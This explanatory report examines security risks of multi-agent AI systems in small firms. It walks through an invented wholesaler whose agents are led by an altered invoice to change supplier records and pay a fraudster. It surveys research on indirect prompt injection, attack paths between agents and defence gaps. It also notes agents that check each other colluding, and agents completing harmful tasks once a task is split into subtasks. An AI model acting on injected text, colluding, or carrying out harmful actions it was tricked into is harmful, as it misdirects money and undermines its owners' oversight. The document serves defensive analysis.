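# Security risks of multi-agent AI frameworks in small and medium enterprises

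## AI agents in a small firm: the parts and an example

A multi-agent AI framework is software for building AI agents and connecting them to one another and to a business's systems, such as mail, stock records and payments. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, using a tool to carry it out, observing the result and planning again. Software suppliers now offer small and medium enterprises sets of agents that can pass routine office work from one to the next with little human attention. This creates a security risk because some agents read material that outsiders write, while others can spend money or change records. When these agents are connected, an outsider's text could influence payments or records. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can influence it.

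### What counts as a small firm

In the European Union a firm's size class depends on its headcount and on one financial measure, either annual turnover or balance sheet total. The European Commission's *SME definition* gives these limits:

| Class | Staff | Turnover | or balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
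| Medium | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |

A firm that belongs to a larger group may have to count the group's staff and money too.

Writing from South Africa often uses SMME, short for "small, medium and micro enterprises" (Government Gazette, 2023), instead of SME, which makes the inclusion of the smallest firms explicit. South Africa replaced its size criteria in May 2026, according to Acts Online's *National Small Business Act* (2026), and its turnover limits vary by sector. In wholesale, a small enterprise has 11 to 50 full-time staff and a turnover of at most R150 million, according to *SME CRITERIA UPDATED*, a summary by the law firm Shepstone & Wylie. A wholesaler with 20 employees would normally be small under both systems. Here, "small firm" covers the whole range from micro to medium.

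### The parts of an agent system

A language model on its own only produces text, so a person has to act on it (Granados, 2026). If an office worker gives it an invoice to deal with, it returns a list of steps for the worker to carry out. An agent can carry out such steps itself by using tools, which are functions or services it can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment interface. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the term "harness" for the software that turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model as new input. The study also cautions that "planning" describes only what the output looks like and does not imply human-like understanding.

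At each turn of the loop, the model works from its context window, the text it can process at that moment. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and any documents the agent has opened. Information that must last longer goes into stored memory, which is called shared memory when several agents read from or write to it.

An agent's privilege is what it is technically able to read, change or spend. Privilege comes from the accounts, keys and permissions the agent has been given, and it can be much wider than the agent's instructions. For example, an agent instructed to pay only approved invoices has the privilege to make any payment if its bank key allows it.

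Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The agents may be linked by messages, calls from one program to another, or shared files. The system often has an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Delegation means handing over a task along with any authority the receiving agent needs to carry it out.

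Agent frameworks supply these parts ready-made, but they differ in ways that affect security. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) compares how two of them handle short-term memory: LangGraph saves the state of the whole run, while CrewAI keeps a separate context for each task and fetches further information when the task needs it. A firm that picks a framework therefore also picks a default for how much each agent sees, perhaps without noticing.

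Two open standards cover the connections, and A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using them together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives applications a standard way to offer tools and data to a language model. A connector inside the application exchanges messages with a server, which might provide access to a stock database or a mailbox (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers communication between agents, including agents from different vendors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and delegate tasks without a person arranging the handoff. Both standards are young. A2A's first stable version dates from March 2026, and the MCP project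 released its current specification that July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### A wholesaler with five agents

Suppose a wholesaler of catering supplies has 20 employees and runs five agents on one framework. The company is invented, but *Agentic AI Frameworks in SMMEs* (Olujimi, Owolawi and colleagues, 2025), a review of agent frameworks for small firms, describes stock control and procurement as jobs for cooperating agents. The wholesaler's agents share a memory that holds one record for each open invoice. The firm also keeps a supplier file with each supplier's address, terms and bank account.

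| Agent | Reads | Writes | May do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Invoice records, reports from the other agents | Tasks for the other agents | Start any of the other four agents |
| Mail reader | Incoming mail and attachments | Invoice records | Send mail from the accounts address |
| Stock agent | Stock database, delivery notes | Stock counts, receipt marks on invoice records | Correct stock counts |
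| Purchasing agent | Invoice records, orders, price lists, supplier file | Orders, supplier file, approval marks on invoice records | Place orders, change a supplier's details |
| Payments agent | Invoice records, supplier file, bank balance | Payment log | Send transfers of up to €5,000 without a person's approval |

One morning a packaging supplier mails an invoice for 200 cartons of paper cups, €4,800 in all. It travels as follows.

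1. The mail reader opens the message and the PDF. It creates an invoice record with the supplier's name, the invoice and order numbers, the amount, the due date and the supplier's bank account, and adds a short summary of the covering message.
2. The orchestrator picks up the new record and delegates two checks, one to the stock agent and one to the purchasing agent.
3. The stock agent looks up the order number, finds a delivery of 200 cartons two days earlier, and marks the goods as received.
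4. The purchasing agent compares the invoice with the original order and with the supplier file. Price, quantity and bank account all agree, so it marks the invoice as approved.
5. The orchestrator delegates the payment. The payments agent reads the record, takes the account number from the supplier file, sends €4,800 and logs the transfer.

The payments agent acted on a record the mail reader wrote, two marks from other agents, and a file the purchasing agent can change. It did not open the supplier's message, and no employee handled the invoice because the amount was below the €5,000 limit.

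### Workflows, single agents and multi-agent systems

The wholesaler could have automated the same invoice in two other ways, and products of all three kinds can look alike from the outside.

In a fixed workflow, a program runs the steps in an order a developer chose beforehand. It might call a language model once, to extract the amount and order number from the PDF, and then do the matching in plain code. Wibowo and Polyzos reserve the word "agent" for systems in which the model determines the course of action, and Reid and colleagues likewise exclude anything without the loop. Because the steps of a fixed workflow are set in advance, a misleading invoice can put a wrong value into it but cannot add a step.

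The wholesaler could also run one agent with many tools, in which a single model running in one loop is connected to the mailbox, the stock database, the order system and the bank. It would do the same work with the same total privilege, but everything would pass through one context window. The model would therefore decide whether to call the bank based on text that includes the supplier's PDF. This would still be a single-agent system, however many tools it had, because a tool, as the A2A Project describes it, performs a specific function on structured input and has no loop of its own.

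With five agents, each loop has its own context and a narrower set of privileges. The drawback is that one agent's output becomes another's input.

Few organisations had gone this far by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. In systems with several agentic parts, a router typically passed each query, with the whole original context, to a specialist agent, and often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools were an exception, because some start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation use explicit protocols to connect agents across several business functions, which is close to what the wholesaler does. Their sample also provides little evidence about firms of 20 people.

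A small firm can still end up with linked agents that nobody designed as a system. Reid and colleagues note that productivity agents working for different people may interact through shared documents, calendars or code. If a sales assistant from one vendor writes to a calendar that a purchasing assistant from another vendor reads, the two assistants already fit the definition.

### Prompt injection

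Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its source has no right to instruct the model. David C dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model; in the indirect form, an attacker without access to the system plants it in something the model will read later. In the article's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The indirect form is the obvious worry for the wholesaler, since anyone who knows the accounts address can send text to the mail reader.

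Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older weakness in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program passes them to the database to execute. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that current language models have no equivalent. A model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's instruction and the stranger's email are both earlier parts of that sequence, so he warns that prompt injection may never go away completely.

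Developers wrap each part of the input in labels that mark it as the developer's instructions, the user's request or a tool's output, and they train models to give some labels priority over others. This makes attacks harder, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that it does not create a hard security boundary, because it still depends on how the model responds to the labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label.

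*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same space, unless something enforces a separation between them. The proof does not show that attacks must succeed often.

The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's privileges. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a component that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. With the mail reader's tools alone, an attacker could create false invoice records and send mail in the firm's name.

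### An invoice with changed bank details

Six weeks later, a second invoice arrives under the packaging supplier's name, for €4,650. The order number, goods and price are correct. According to the covering message, the supplier has changed banks and wants payment into the new account, which is also listed on the PDF.

The supplier may really have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the message, perhaps from inside the supplier's own mailbox, which would explain the correct order number. The fraudster might have hidden text in the PDF aimed at the model, but the fraud could work without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that separating instructions from data would still leave a gap, because hostile data can end up in a tool's arguments (the values an agent passes to the tool) even when the agent follows no outside instruction. The account number is one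 of these values, and the mail reader's job is to copy it from the invoice into the record.

The mail reader creates the record, with the new account number and a summary that mentions the change of bank. The stock agent finds the delivery and marks the goods as received. The purchasing agent finds that the price and quantity match the order but the account number does not match the supplier file. The summary in the record offers an explanation for the mismatch. The purchasing agent has permission to update the file, and the payments agent will send the money to whatever account the file contains.

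## What systematic reviews report

Researchers have reviewed two bodies of work relevant to a firm like the wholesaler, one on what AI agents can do for small businesses and the other on how attackers can misuse agents. In a systematic review, researchers search chosen databases with fixed terms and keep only the papers that meet stated rules, so that others can check the selection. Several of the reviews discussed here follow PRISMA, a standard for reporting how many records the researchers found, how many they dropped at each stage and why.

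### Agent frameworks for small firms

Olujimi and colleagues published their review of agent frameworks for small firms in June 2025. They asked how agentic AI had advanced, how it differs from older business AI, which frameworks small firms could use, and what helps or hinders adoption. In December 2024 they searched five academic databases, along with grey literature such as preprints and industry reports, and collected 5,564 records. Removing duplicates and everything published before 2019 left 1,300. Screening cut these to 262, and a full reading left 66 studies, 43 peer-reviewed and 23 from the grey literature. Almost half of the 66 dated from 2024.

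The reviews report that agents can operate continuously with little supervision, lower costs by automating routine work, and help smaller firms compete with larger ones. The barriers to adoption are shortages of money and computing infrastructure, a lack of technical skill, poor data, old software that is hard to connect, employees' fear for their jobs, and unclear regulation. Cloud services, open-source tools, training, partnerships and government support can lower these barriers. The reviews also suggest that a firm start with one agent for one function and add others later. A firm that does this can easily end up with a multi-agent system like the wholesaler's, which has five agents.

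The evidence for the benefits is thin, and the review acknowledges that few studies have measured results in small firms. For lower costs, it cites a 2022 article on innovation and sustainability in small firms, published a year before Microsoft's AutoGen framework appeared. The barriers are better supported because they come largely from studies of small firms, though most of those studies concern AI in general rather than agents.

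Olujimi and colleagues describe ten frameworks and compare four of them:

| Framework | Cost | Scalability | Suitability for small firms | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Low | High | User-friendly, good for small teams | Needs technical setup |
| AutoGen | Low | Moderate | Modular, suits logistics | Little documentation |
| CrewAI | Low | Moderate | Strong where several agents collaborate | Moderate scalability |
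| Semantic Kernel | Low | High | Connects language models to tools | Complex for non-technical staff |

The comparison gives all four frameworks the same cost rating because they are open source, although a firm still has to pay for the language model and for someone to set up the system. It does not cover security, including what an agent can access by default, which agents share memory, and whether a framework can hold a payment until a person approves it.

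The rest of the review contains little more on security. It mentions resistance to adversarial attacks as a research trend. A passage on ethics says that many small firms have limited cybersecurity infrastructure, which raises the risk of data breaches and unauthorised access when they adopt cloud-based AI, but it cites a general OpenAI paper on governing agents rather than a study of small firms. The review recommends explainable AI, staff training in ethics, and compliance with data protection law, none of which would limit what a compromised payments agent could do. Under future work, it calls for developers to build "robust cybersecurity protocols" into the frameworks, but it does not discuss prompt injection.

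### How reliable the small-firm review is

The review scored each paper on five questions, with 3 points for "yes", 2 for "partial" and 1 for "no", and set the pass mark at 7.5. Because the lowest possible score is 5, the pass mark is only a quarter of the way up the usable scale, although the review describes it as half of the maximum of 15. An article on robotic process automation passed with 8 points from three "partial" and two "no" ratings, with the "no" ratings given for the reliability of its findings and the credibility of its source. A paper on predicting film ratings passed with 9 points despite a "no" on whether its findings matched the aim of the review.

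The review also applied its topic criteria loosely. It excluded 100 papers at the last stage because they did not focus on small firms, yet only ten of the 66 papers it kept mention small firms in their titles. The others include a paper on generating three-dimensional views with image models and one on machine translation with LangGraph. The translation paper received all 15 points, although the scoring rules reserve full marks for work that directly addresses agentic AI in small firms. The total of 66 therefore greatly overstates the amount of research on agents in small firms.

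The paper's account of the frameworks also contains errors. It counts nine frameworks but describes ten. It presents LangGraph as a way to combine language models with knowledge graphs, but LangGraph's graphs represent the steps of a workflow. Its reference for OpenAI's Swarm is a paper about GPTSwarm, a different project.

Parts of the comparison are also out of date. OpenAI replaced Swarm with its Agents SDK in March 2025, three months before the review appeared. In October 2025, Microsoft introduced its Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, two of the four frameworks compared. A small firm that chose between them based on these ratings would soon have had to migrate.

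### What security researchers have studied

Olujimi and colleagues required a term for small firms in their search but included no term for security. The security reviews covered work on agents together with attacks or defences, and none selected papers by firm size. Neither Olujimi and colleagues' review nor any of the six security studies discussed below covers agent security in small firms, so the findings that follow concern agent systems in general.

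*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records in six databases under the PRISMA guidelines. It groups the papers by the part of the agent that an attack exploits, and a paper can appear in more than one group.

| Layer | Function | Example at the wholesaler | Papers |
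|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in and interprets input | Mail reader opens an invoice | 56 (66%) |
| Brain | Reasons, plans and keeps track of goals | Purchasing agent considers a changed bank account | 35 (41%) |
| Interaction | Exchanges information with other agents and shared memory | Agents read each other's marks on an invoice record | 24 (28%) |
| Action | Calls tools and runs code | Payments agent sends a transfer | 4 (4.7%) |

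The tool layer, through which an agent can send money out of the firm, has received the least research attention. Hossain and colleagues attribute this more to the difficulty of testing than to lower risk. Researchers can test a misleading prompt with only access to a language model, but testing an attack on tools requires a working agent with realistic tools.

The 4.7% is probably too low, because the review's own breakdown of attack types lists nine different papers under the action layer. That would make the share about 11%, still the smallest of the four.

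The most prominent figure in one review is that papers on attacks outnumber papers on defences by 3.9 to 1 (47 against 12). Elsewhere the review counts 17 papers on defences, which would make the ratio 2.8 to 1. Its percentages for the quality of the papers also fit a total of 87 better than 85. Attacks receive more research than defences on either count, but the figures are not reliable to a decimal place.

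Of the 85 papers Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 39 deal with multi-agent systems, but the subject is still short of realistic tests. They rated each paper from 0 to 5 on four qualities. Real-world applicability scored lowest, with an average of 2.9, while the clarity of the assumptions about the attacker averaged 4.1.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a "systematization of knowledge", reaches a similar conclusion about where defences are missing. It divides an agent's work into what the agent believes about the world, what it intends to do and what it has permission to do. Most published defences address beliefs and intentions, and few address permissions. The paper describes a mismatch between an agent's permissions, which usually stay fixed, and its trustworthiness, which changes with what it has just read. For example, the wholesaler's payments agent can send €5,000 whether the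 record it has read is genuine or forged. The size of the paper's evidence base is unclear, since it variously reports more than 200 papers, 87 and 81.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies 116 papers, selected from 1,634 records, by which part of the system an attack targets and when the attack takes effect. Some attacks work at once or within a single session. Others plant something in memory that does harm in a later session, or have no fixed time limit, such as a hidden trigger trained into a model. For instance, if a false invoice led the wholesaler's purchasing agent to change the supplier file, the firm could pay a genuine invoice into the fraudster's account weeks later, and neither that invoice nor the message that came with it would look wrong.

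Chu's classification combines seven parts of the system with four time classes, which gives 28 combinations. Six of these cover slow attacks on coordination between agents, on the supply chain of tools and models, and on governance. These six are 21% of the combinations but account for only 9 of the 144 classifications (6.3%). Chu also found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting beyond one session. A supplier could therefore report excellent benchmark results for a product never tested against the delayed version of the invoice fraud.

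Chu did the classification alone and did not check whether a second person would agree, but the share stayed below 9% under different assignments. The selection rules probably understate the gap, if anything, because Chu included 26 recent papers specifically because they covered neglected areas. The further claim that the neglected attacks are the most severe is a judgement that counting papers cannot establish.

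Chu also argues that a defence in one part of the system cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter that checks only incoming mail will miss an attack that changes only the supplier file. This follows from the assumption that the parts have no data in common, which is often false in real attacks. In the invoice fraud, the same account number appears in the message, the invoice record and possibly the supplier file, so a check at any of these points could detect the fraud. Each defence still covers only part of the system, and a firm needs to know what it leaves unchecked.

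### Whether having several agents makes the difference

When an attack on five connected agents succeeds, the connections may have caused the failure, but a single agent with the same tools might have failed in the same way. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examines how well researchers have separated these possibilities. It reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, gathered from security and AI venues and by following citations. Of these, 115 were peer-reviewed or had at least ten citations. The review uses the other 82 more sparingly, mainly as signs of where the field is heading. It also traces how attacks move through such systems and where defences can interrupt them, and audits the 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate security.

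The right test depends on the kind of failure, and for some failures it is a comparison with a single agent. Yang and colleagues identified 21 works that studied such failures, but only six made the comparison. For example, to find out whether splitting the wholesaler's work among five agents makes invoice fraud more likely to succeed, a researcher could give the same false invoices to one agent that has all five agents' tools. If that agent pays them just as often, the connections between the five agents don't explain the fraud's success.

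Other failures have no equivalent in a single agent, such as secret cooperation between two agents that are supposed to check each other. Here the researcher has to keep several agents and change the relation between them, for example by cutting one line of communication. Of 36 works on failures of this sort, 12 included such a test. (Some works studied both sorts.)

Researchers have often shown that attacks on multi-agent systems can succeed, but have seldom shown that the multi-agent design was responsible. The wholesaler cannot tell from this evidence whether merging its five agents into one would be safer. Olujimi and colleagues call for experiments comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems in small firms, but the criteria they name are effectiveness, cost and maintainability, not security.

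The audit also gives firms reason to be careful with published attack rates. Thirteen of the 44 works calculated an "attack success rate", but they used the term for different things. One evaluation may count individual messages and another whole runs, and what counts as success also varies. A rate of 60% in one therefore cannot be compared with 60% in another. Only 18 works stated exactly how many agents they tested, so it is often impossible to tell whether a result comes from a system the size of the wholesaler's.

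Working out why an attack succeeded is harder still. Twenty works recorded the full sequence of events, but only one of these mapped which events depended on which. A plain log of the invoice fraud would show that the mail reader wrote a record, the purchasing agent changed a file and the payments agent sent money, but not whether the transfer would have happened without the changed file. Yang and colleagues recommend checking this by replaying the run with one step removed.

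Nearly all the evaluations took place in closed settings. In 42 of the 44, the set of agents was fixed before the test began, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under a single administrator. The evaluations therefore leave out a situation that small firms may well meet, in which a supplier's or customer's agent starts exchanging messages with their own. Ten of the evaluations used deception games or negotiations. According to the review, a weakness demonstrated in a controlled test may not be common in systems that businesses use.

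### Whether existing security guidance covers agents

A small firm is more likely to follow a published security framework, meaning a set of recommended practices rather than software for building agents, than to read research papers. In *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, Metin, Karaca and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt an established framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2025 they searched three databases, found 337 records and kept 30 peer-reviewed papers, all from 2024 or 2025. They sorted the threats into attacks on an agent's reasoning, tools, memory and interactions with other agents. They then matched the findings to the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

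Some of the resulting advice would suit a firm of any size. Under "identify", a firm should list the tools and stored knowledge its agents use along with its other assets. Under "protect", it should give each agent only the tools and permissions it needs. Under "recover", it should remember that a backup may contain the same poisoned memory as the live system. The wholesaler could apply all of this to its supplier file.

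Other recommendations come straight from research prototypes, including a blockchain that records what each agent contributed, and "police" and "doctor" agents that watch and repair the others. A firm with 20 employees could hardly run these, and each additional agent would also need protection. Metin and colleagues have not tested the adapted framework in an organisation, and write that it needs empirical validation before it could inform official guidance.

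Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty compared existing guidance on a larger scale in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, released in March 2026 and written in response to a NIST request for information. They listed 193 threats in nine categories and scored 16 security frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale, expecting an adequate framework to average at least 2. Average scores across all 16 were lowest for non-determinism, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions (1.231), and for data leakage (1.340). The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, scored highest overall (65.3%) and for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest for development and operation.

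The paper also states that no framework covers the majority of any single category, which seems to contradict the 65.3% figure for OWASP's guidance. An overall share cannot be higher than the highest share among its parts, so if the guidance covered half or less of every category, it could not cover 65.3% of the whole list. Both statements can be true only if they use different measures.

One plausible explanation is that 65.3% is an average score expressed as a share of the maximum. The average would then be 1.96 out of 3, just under the expected minimum of 2, and "majority coverage" would mean something stricter, such as full marks for most of the threats in a category. If the scale starts at 1, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33%. The order of the frameworks is more informative than the percentages, and on this reading a firm that followed the OWASP guidance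 could not assume that it had dealt with 65% of the threats.

That order depends on the list of threats, which a generative AI model first drafted. The authors compiled a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters, then prompted the model to look for threats in each part and explain why each threat differed from known risks to single models, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI carried out the first review, in which the authors revised or removed candidates that were redundant, inaccurate or out of scope. They were still searching the literature on the individual threats when they published.

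A model prompted in this way can produce a long list of plausible threats, but a long list is not evidence that attackers use them or that they cause much damage. The selection also leans towards large installations. It includes the monitoring of graphics processors, the order in which servers restart, and differences between versions of image models, which would seldom concern a firm that rents its agents from a supplier. Other items fit small firms well. One is that a task split among five agents can produce five requests for approval, until the person responsible starts approving them without reading them. The wholesaler cannot tell from a framework's average score whether its points come from threats like this one or from advice on graphics processors.

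## How connections enlarge the attack surface

### Attack surface, vulnerability and risk

The wholesaler's accounts address is part of its attack surface because anyone can write to it. An open address leads to harm only when there is also a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone turn influence into an effect the firm does not want. One example is a purchasing agent that accepts a change of bank account because the invoice itself explains the change. Risk combines the likelihood that someone will exploit a vulnerability with the damage that would follow. The damage from the altered invoice is €4,650, or more if later payments go to the same account.

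Wibowo and Polyzos treat every added capability as an addition to the attack surface and describe three stages of growth. A single agent has a model, memory and tools, each of which an attacker can try to influence. A closed multi-agent system adds messages and coordination between agents under one owner's control. An open system adds agents from other developers, which have to find and identify one another. The wholesaler is at the second stage and would reach the third if a supplier's agent began negotiating with its purchasing agent. A firm can shrink its attack surface by using ordinary program code instead of a language model for predictable tasks, such as comparing the account number on an invoice with the one in the supplier file.

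### Counting channels

In a star, each agent exchanges messages only with the orchestrator. A star of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, each carrying messages both ways, so it has 2(*n* − 1) one-way channels. In a full mesh, every agent can write to every other agent, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) channels. The wholesaler's five agents have 8 channels in a star and would have 20 in a mesh. Ten agents would have 18 in a star and 90 in a mesh.

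The wholesaler's system would be a star if its agents did not also share invoice records. The mail reader, stock agent and purchasing agent write to these records, and the orchestrator, purchasing agent and payments agent read them. This adds five one-way routes that bypass the orchestrator, including one from the mail reader directly to the payments agent, bringing the total to 13.

Even a correct count of channels is a poor measure of danger, because the damage depends on which tools an outsider's text can reach. At the wholesaler, text from an email can reach every tool in the system in at most two handoffs between agents. Removing the purchasing agent's permission to change supplier details would keep the fraudster's account number out of the file that the payments agent uses, but the number of channels would stay the same. Adding a sixth agent that only read sales figures and wrote a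 weekly report would increase the star's channels from 8 to 10 without giving the fraudster access to any new tool.

Models also follow instructions from some channels more readily than from others. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection through outside content, found that injections in a group chat succeeded against every model tested, while those in email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. This was partly due to how the agent software handled chat messages. Connecting the staff chat to the orchestrator could therefore add more risk than several new links between agents.

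*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when the instruction appeared in a software project's documentation as when it appeared elsewhere. A low success rate is weak reassurance, because an agent that ignores an attack gives its owner no warning of it. When injections against GPT-4o failed, the agent ignored them in 81.3% of cases and explicitly refused them in only 0.7%.

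### Following an attack from entry to damage

Yang and colleagues describe an attack as a path with a starting position, one or more interfaces that it crosses, and a failure of the system at the end. They distinguish four starting positions:

- An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, as the fraudster with the invoice does.
- A user-level adversary works through an authorised user's access, such as a dishonest employee.
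- A member adversary controls one or more of the agents.
- An infrastructure adversary controls a shared part, such as the orchestrator or the store of invoice records.

A description of a threat has to state what the attacker can do as well as the attacker's position, because two attackers who each control an agent may differ in whether they can alter messages, change stored records or use another agent's tools.

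The six interfaces are the points where information, decisions or authority move through the system. If the purchasing agent accepts the explanation for the new bank account, the altered invoice crosses all six.

| Interface | What happens there | The altered invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Something enters the system | The mail reader accepts the message and the PDF |
| Message transfer | One agent passes information to another | The orchestrator asks the purchasing agent to check the record |
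| State | An agent stores information that affects later work | The invoice record, and later the supplier file, hold the new account number |
| Authority | An agent uses or hands over a privilege | The purchasing agent changes the file and the payments agent sends €4,650 |
| Collective decision | Several outputs become one decision | The receipt mark and the approval mark together release the payment |
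| Detection | The system observes a problem and can intervene | The account numbers disagree, but no person has to look at a payment below €5,000 |

An attack can cross the interfaces in a different order and can cross the same one more than once. For example, the fraudster's account number passes through stored state twice, first in the record and then in the supplier file.

Yang and colleagues list seven kinds of failure that a path can lead to. The altered invoice leads to what they call a transitive authorisation failure, in which authority passes between agents and has an effect outside its original purpose. The firm let the purchasing agent edit the supplier file to keep it correct, and the fraudster exploited that permission. The other six are the spread of harmful influence beyond the agent where it started, a loss of independence between agents that should check each other, a corrupted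 group decision, a diverted goal, a leak of confidential information, and a loss of service. One attack can cause several of these failures.

In the review's running example, which closely resembles the invoice case, outside content enters a system, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches an agent that can write code or send email. Every step can look valid to the agent that performs it, because the input is permitted, the task is reasonable and the order comes from the usual sender. In the invoice case, someone would have to trace the account number from the email to the bank transfer to notice that the fraudster had chosen it.

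The evidence for such paths is uneven. Yang and colleagues found many studies of harmful text spreading between agents and of one agent manipulating a group's decision, but only one that directly demonstrated an attack on shared resources. Their account of how one failure leads to the next combines results from different papers, since no single study demonstrates the whole chain. In the 44 evaluations they audited, the assumed attacker most often already controls one of the agents, whereas the wholesaler's fraudster starts outside with only an email address.

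### Four ways in which interaction can matter

The path shows where the harm travelled but not whether the connections caused it. To test this, Yang and colleagues classify security effects by what happens when a researcher removes the connection.

An inherited effect stays about the same whether one agent does the work or several share it. For example, if a single agent with all the tools pays a false invoice just as often as the multi-agent system does, then dividing the work neither caused nor reduced the fraud.

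An amplified effect can occur without the connection, but the connection makes it more likely, longer lasting or more damaging. The wholesaler's payments agent never sees the covering message, so it cannot notice odd wording. If this led the five agents to pay such invoices more often than the single agent, the effect would be amplified. The five agents could also pay them less often, because a purchasing agent that works separately from the mail might compare account numbers more strictly. Yang and colleagues accept that interaction sometimes makes a system safer.

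A composition-induced effect appears only when parts come together. Researchers have shown this with pieces of text that are harmless on their own but produce a harmful result once a system combines them. The proper test is to run each piece alone and then the combination, as one study in the review did.

The fourth kind is specific to multi-agent systems because it concerns whether agents are independent of each other. The wholesaler relies on the receipt mark and the approval mark as two independent checks. If both agents run on the same model and rely on the same false summary, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, even without collusion. A researcher could test this by giving the agents different models or separate sources.

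These distinctions affect what a firm should fix. An inherited effect calls for narrower permissions or a better check, because merging or rearranging agents does nothing about it. An amplified or composition-induced effect gives the firm a reason to change the connections between agents.

### Thirteen architectures compared

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, April 2026) is the most direct comparison of single agents with multi-agent systems. The researchers ran three existing tests of harmful requests, covering web browsing, desktop computer use and coding, on 13 arrangements of agents. They kept the requests and scoring rules the same but varied the division of roles and tools, the pattern of communication, and how much of the shared history each agent could see.

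They also recorded whether the system refused each harmful request during planning, refused it during execution, took some harmful action without finishing, or completed it. A success rate alone would not distinguish the first three outcomes. The table gives the browser results for GPT-4o in percent, based on 100 harmful requests and 42 harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Refused in planning | Refused in execution | Harmful action, unfinished | Harmful task completed | Harmless tasks completed |
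|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 92.9 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, step by step | 82 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 92.9 |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 40 | 2 | 20 | 38 | 95.2 |
| Orchestrator and four specialists (star) | 45 | 2 | 22 | 31 | 97.6 |
| Four specialists in a chain | 53 | 6 | 25 | 16 | 95.2 |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 78 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 81.0 |

In the step-by-step arrangement, where the orchestrator sees the result of each action before ordering the next, the completion rate for harmful tasks fell from 10% to 3%. With two specialists that each had some of the browser tools, it rose to 38%. The specialist system was also slightly better at harmless tasks, so a firm that tested only whether its agents did their jobs would have preferred the more dangerous design.

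These results are further evidence against relying on channel counts. The mesh had 12 one-way channels and the star had 8, yet the mesh completed far fewer harmful tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest this happened because each agent in the mesh could see the whole request and recognise it as harmful, while a specialist in the star received only a small instruction, such as to click a button.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that operate a computer through its screen. One model always refused when it worked alone but almost never did when an orchestrator gave it subtasks. The proposed explanation is again that dividing a task hides its purpose. Nearly all refusals in that system came from the orchestrator, before it delegated anything.

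The ranking was different for coding tasks. The step-by-step arrangement, which was the safest in the browser, completed 25% of the harmful coding tasks, compared with 9.4% for a single agent. The chain was worst at 42.5%, perhaps because a harmful request that has passed through a design stage looks like an ordinary specification to the agent that writes the code. Letting agents see one another's full history raised the harmful completion rate in the star from 17.5% to 23.8% but lowered it in the mesh from 20.6% to 15%.

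Much also depended on the model. The next table gives the share of harmful browser tasks that each model completed, in percent.

| Model | One agent | Step by step | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 11 | 40 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 31 | 42 |

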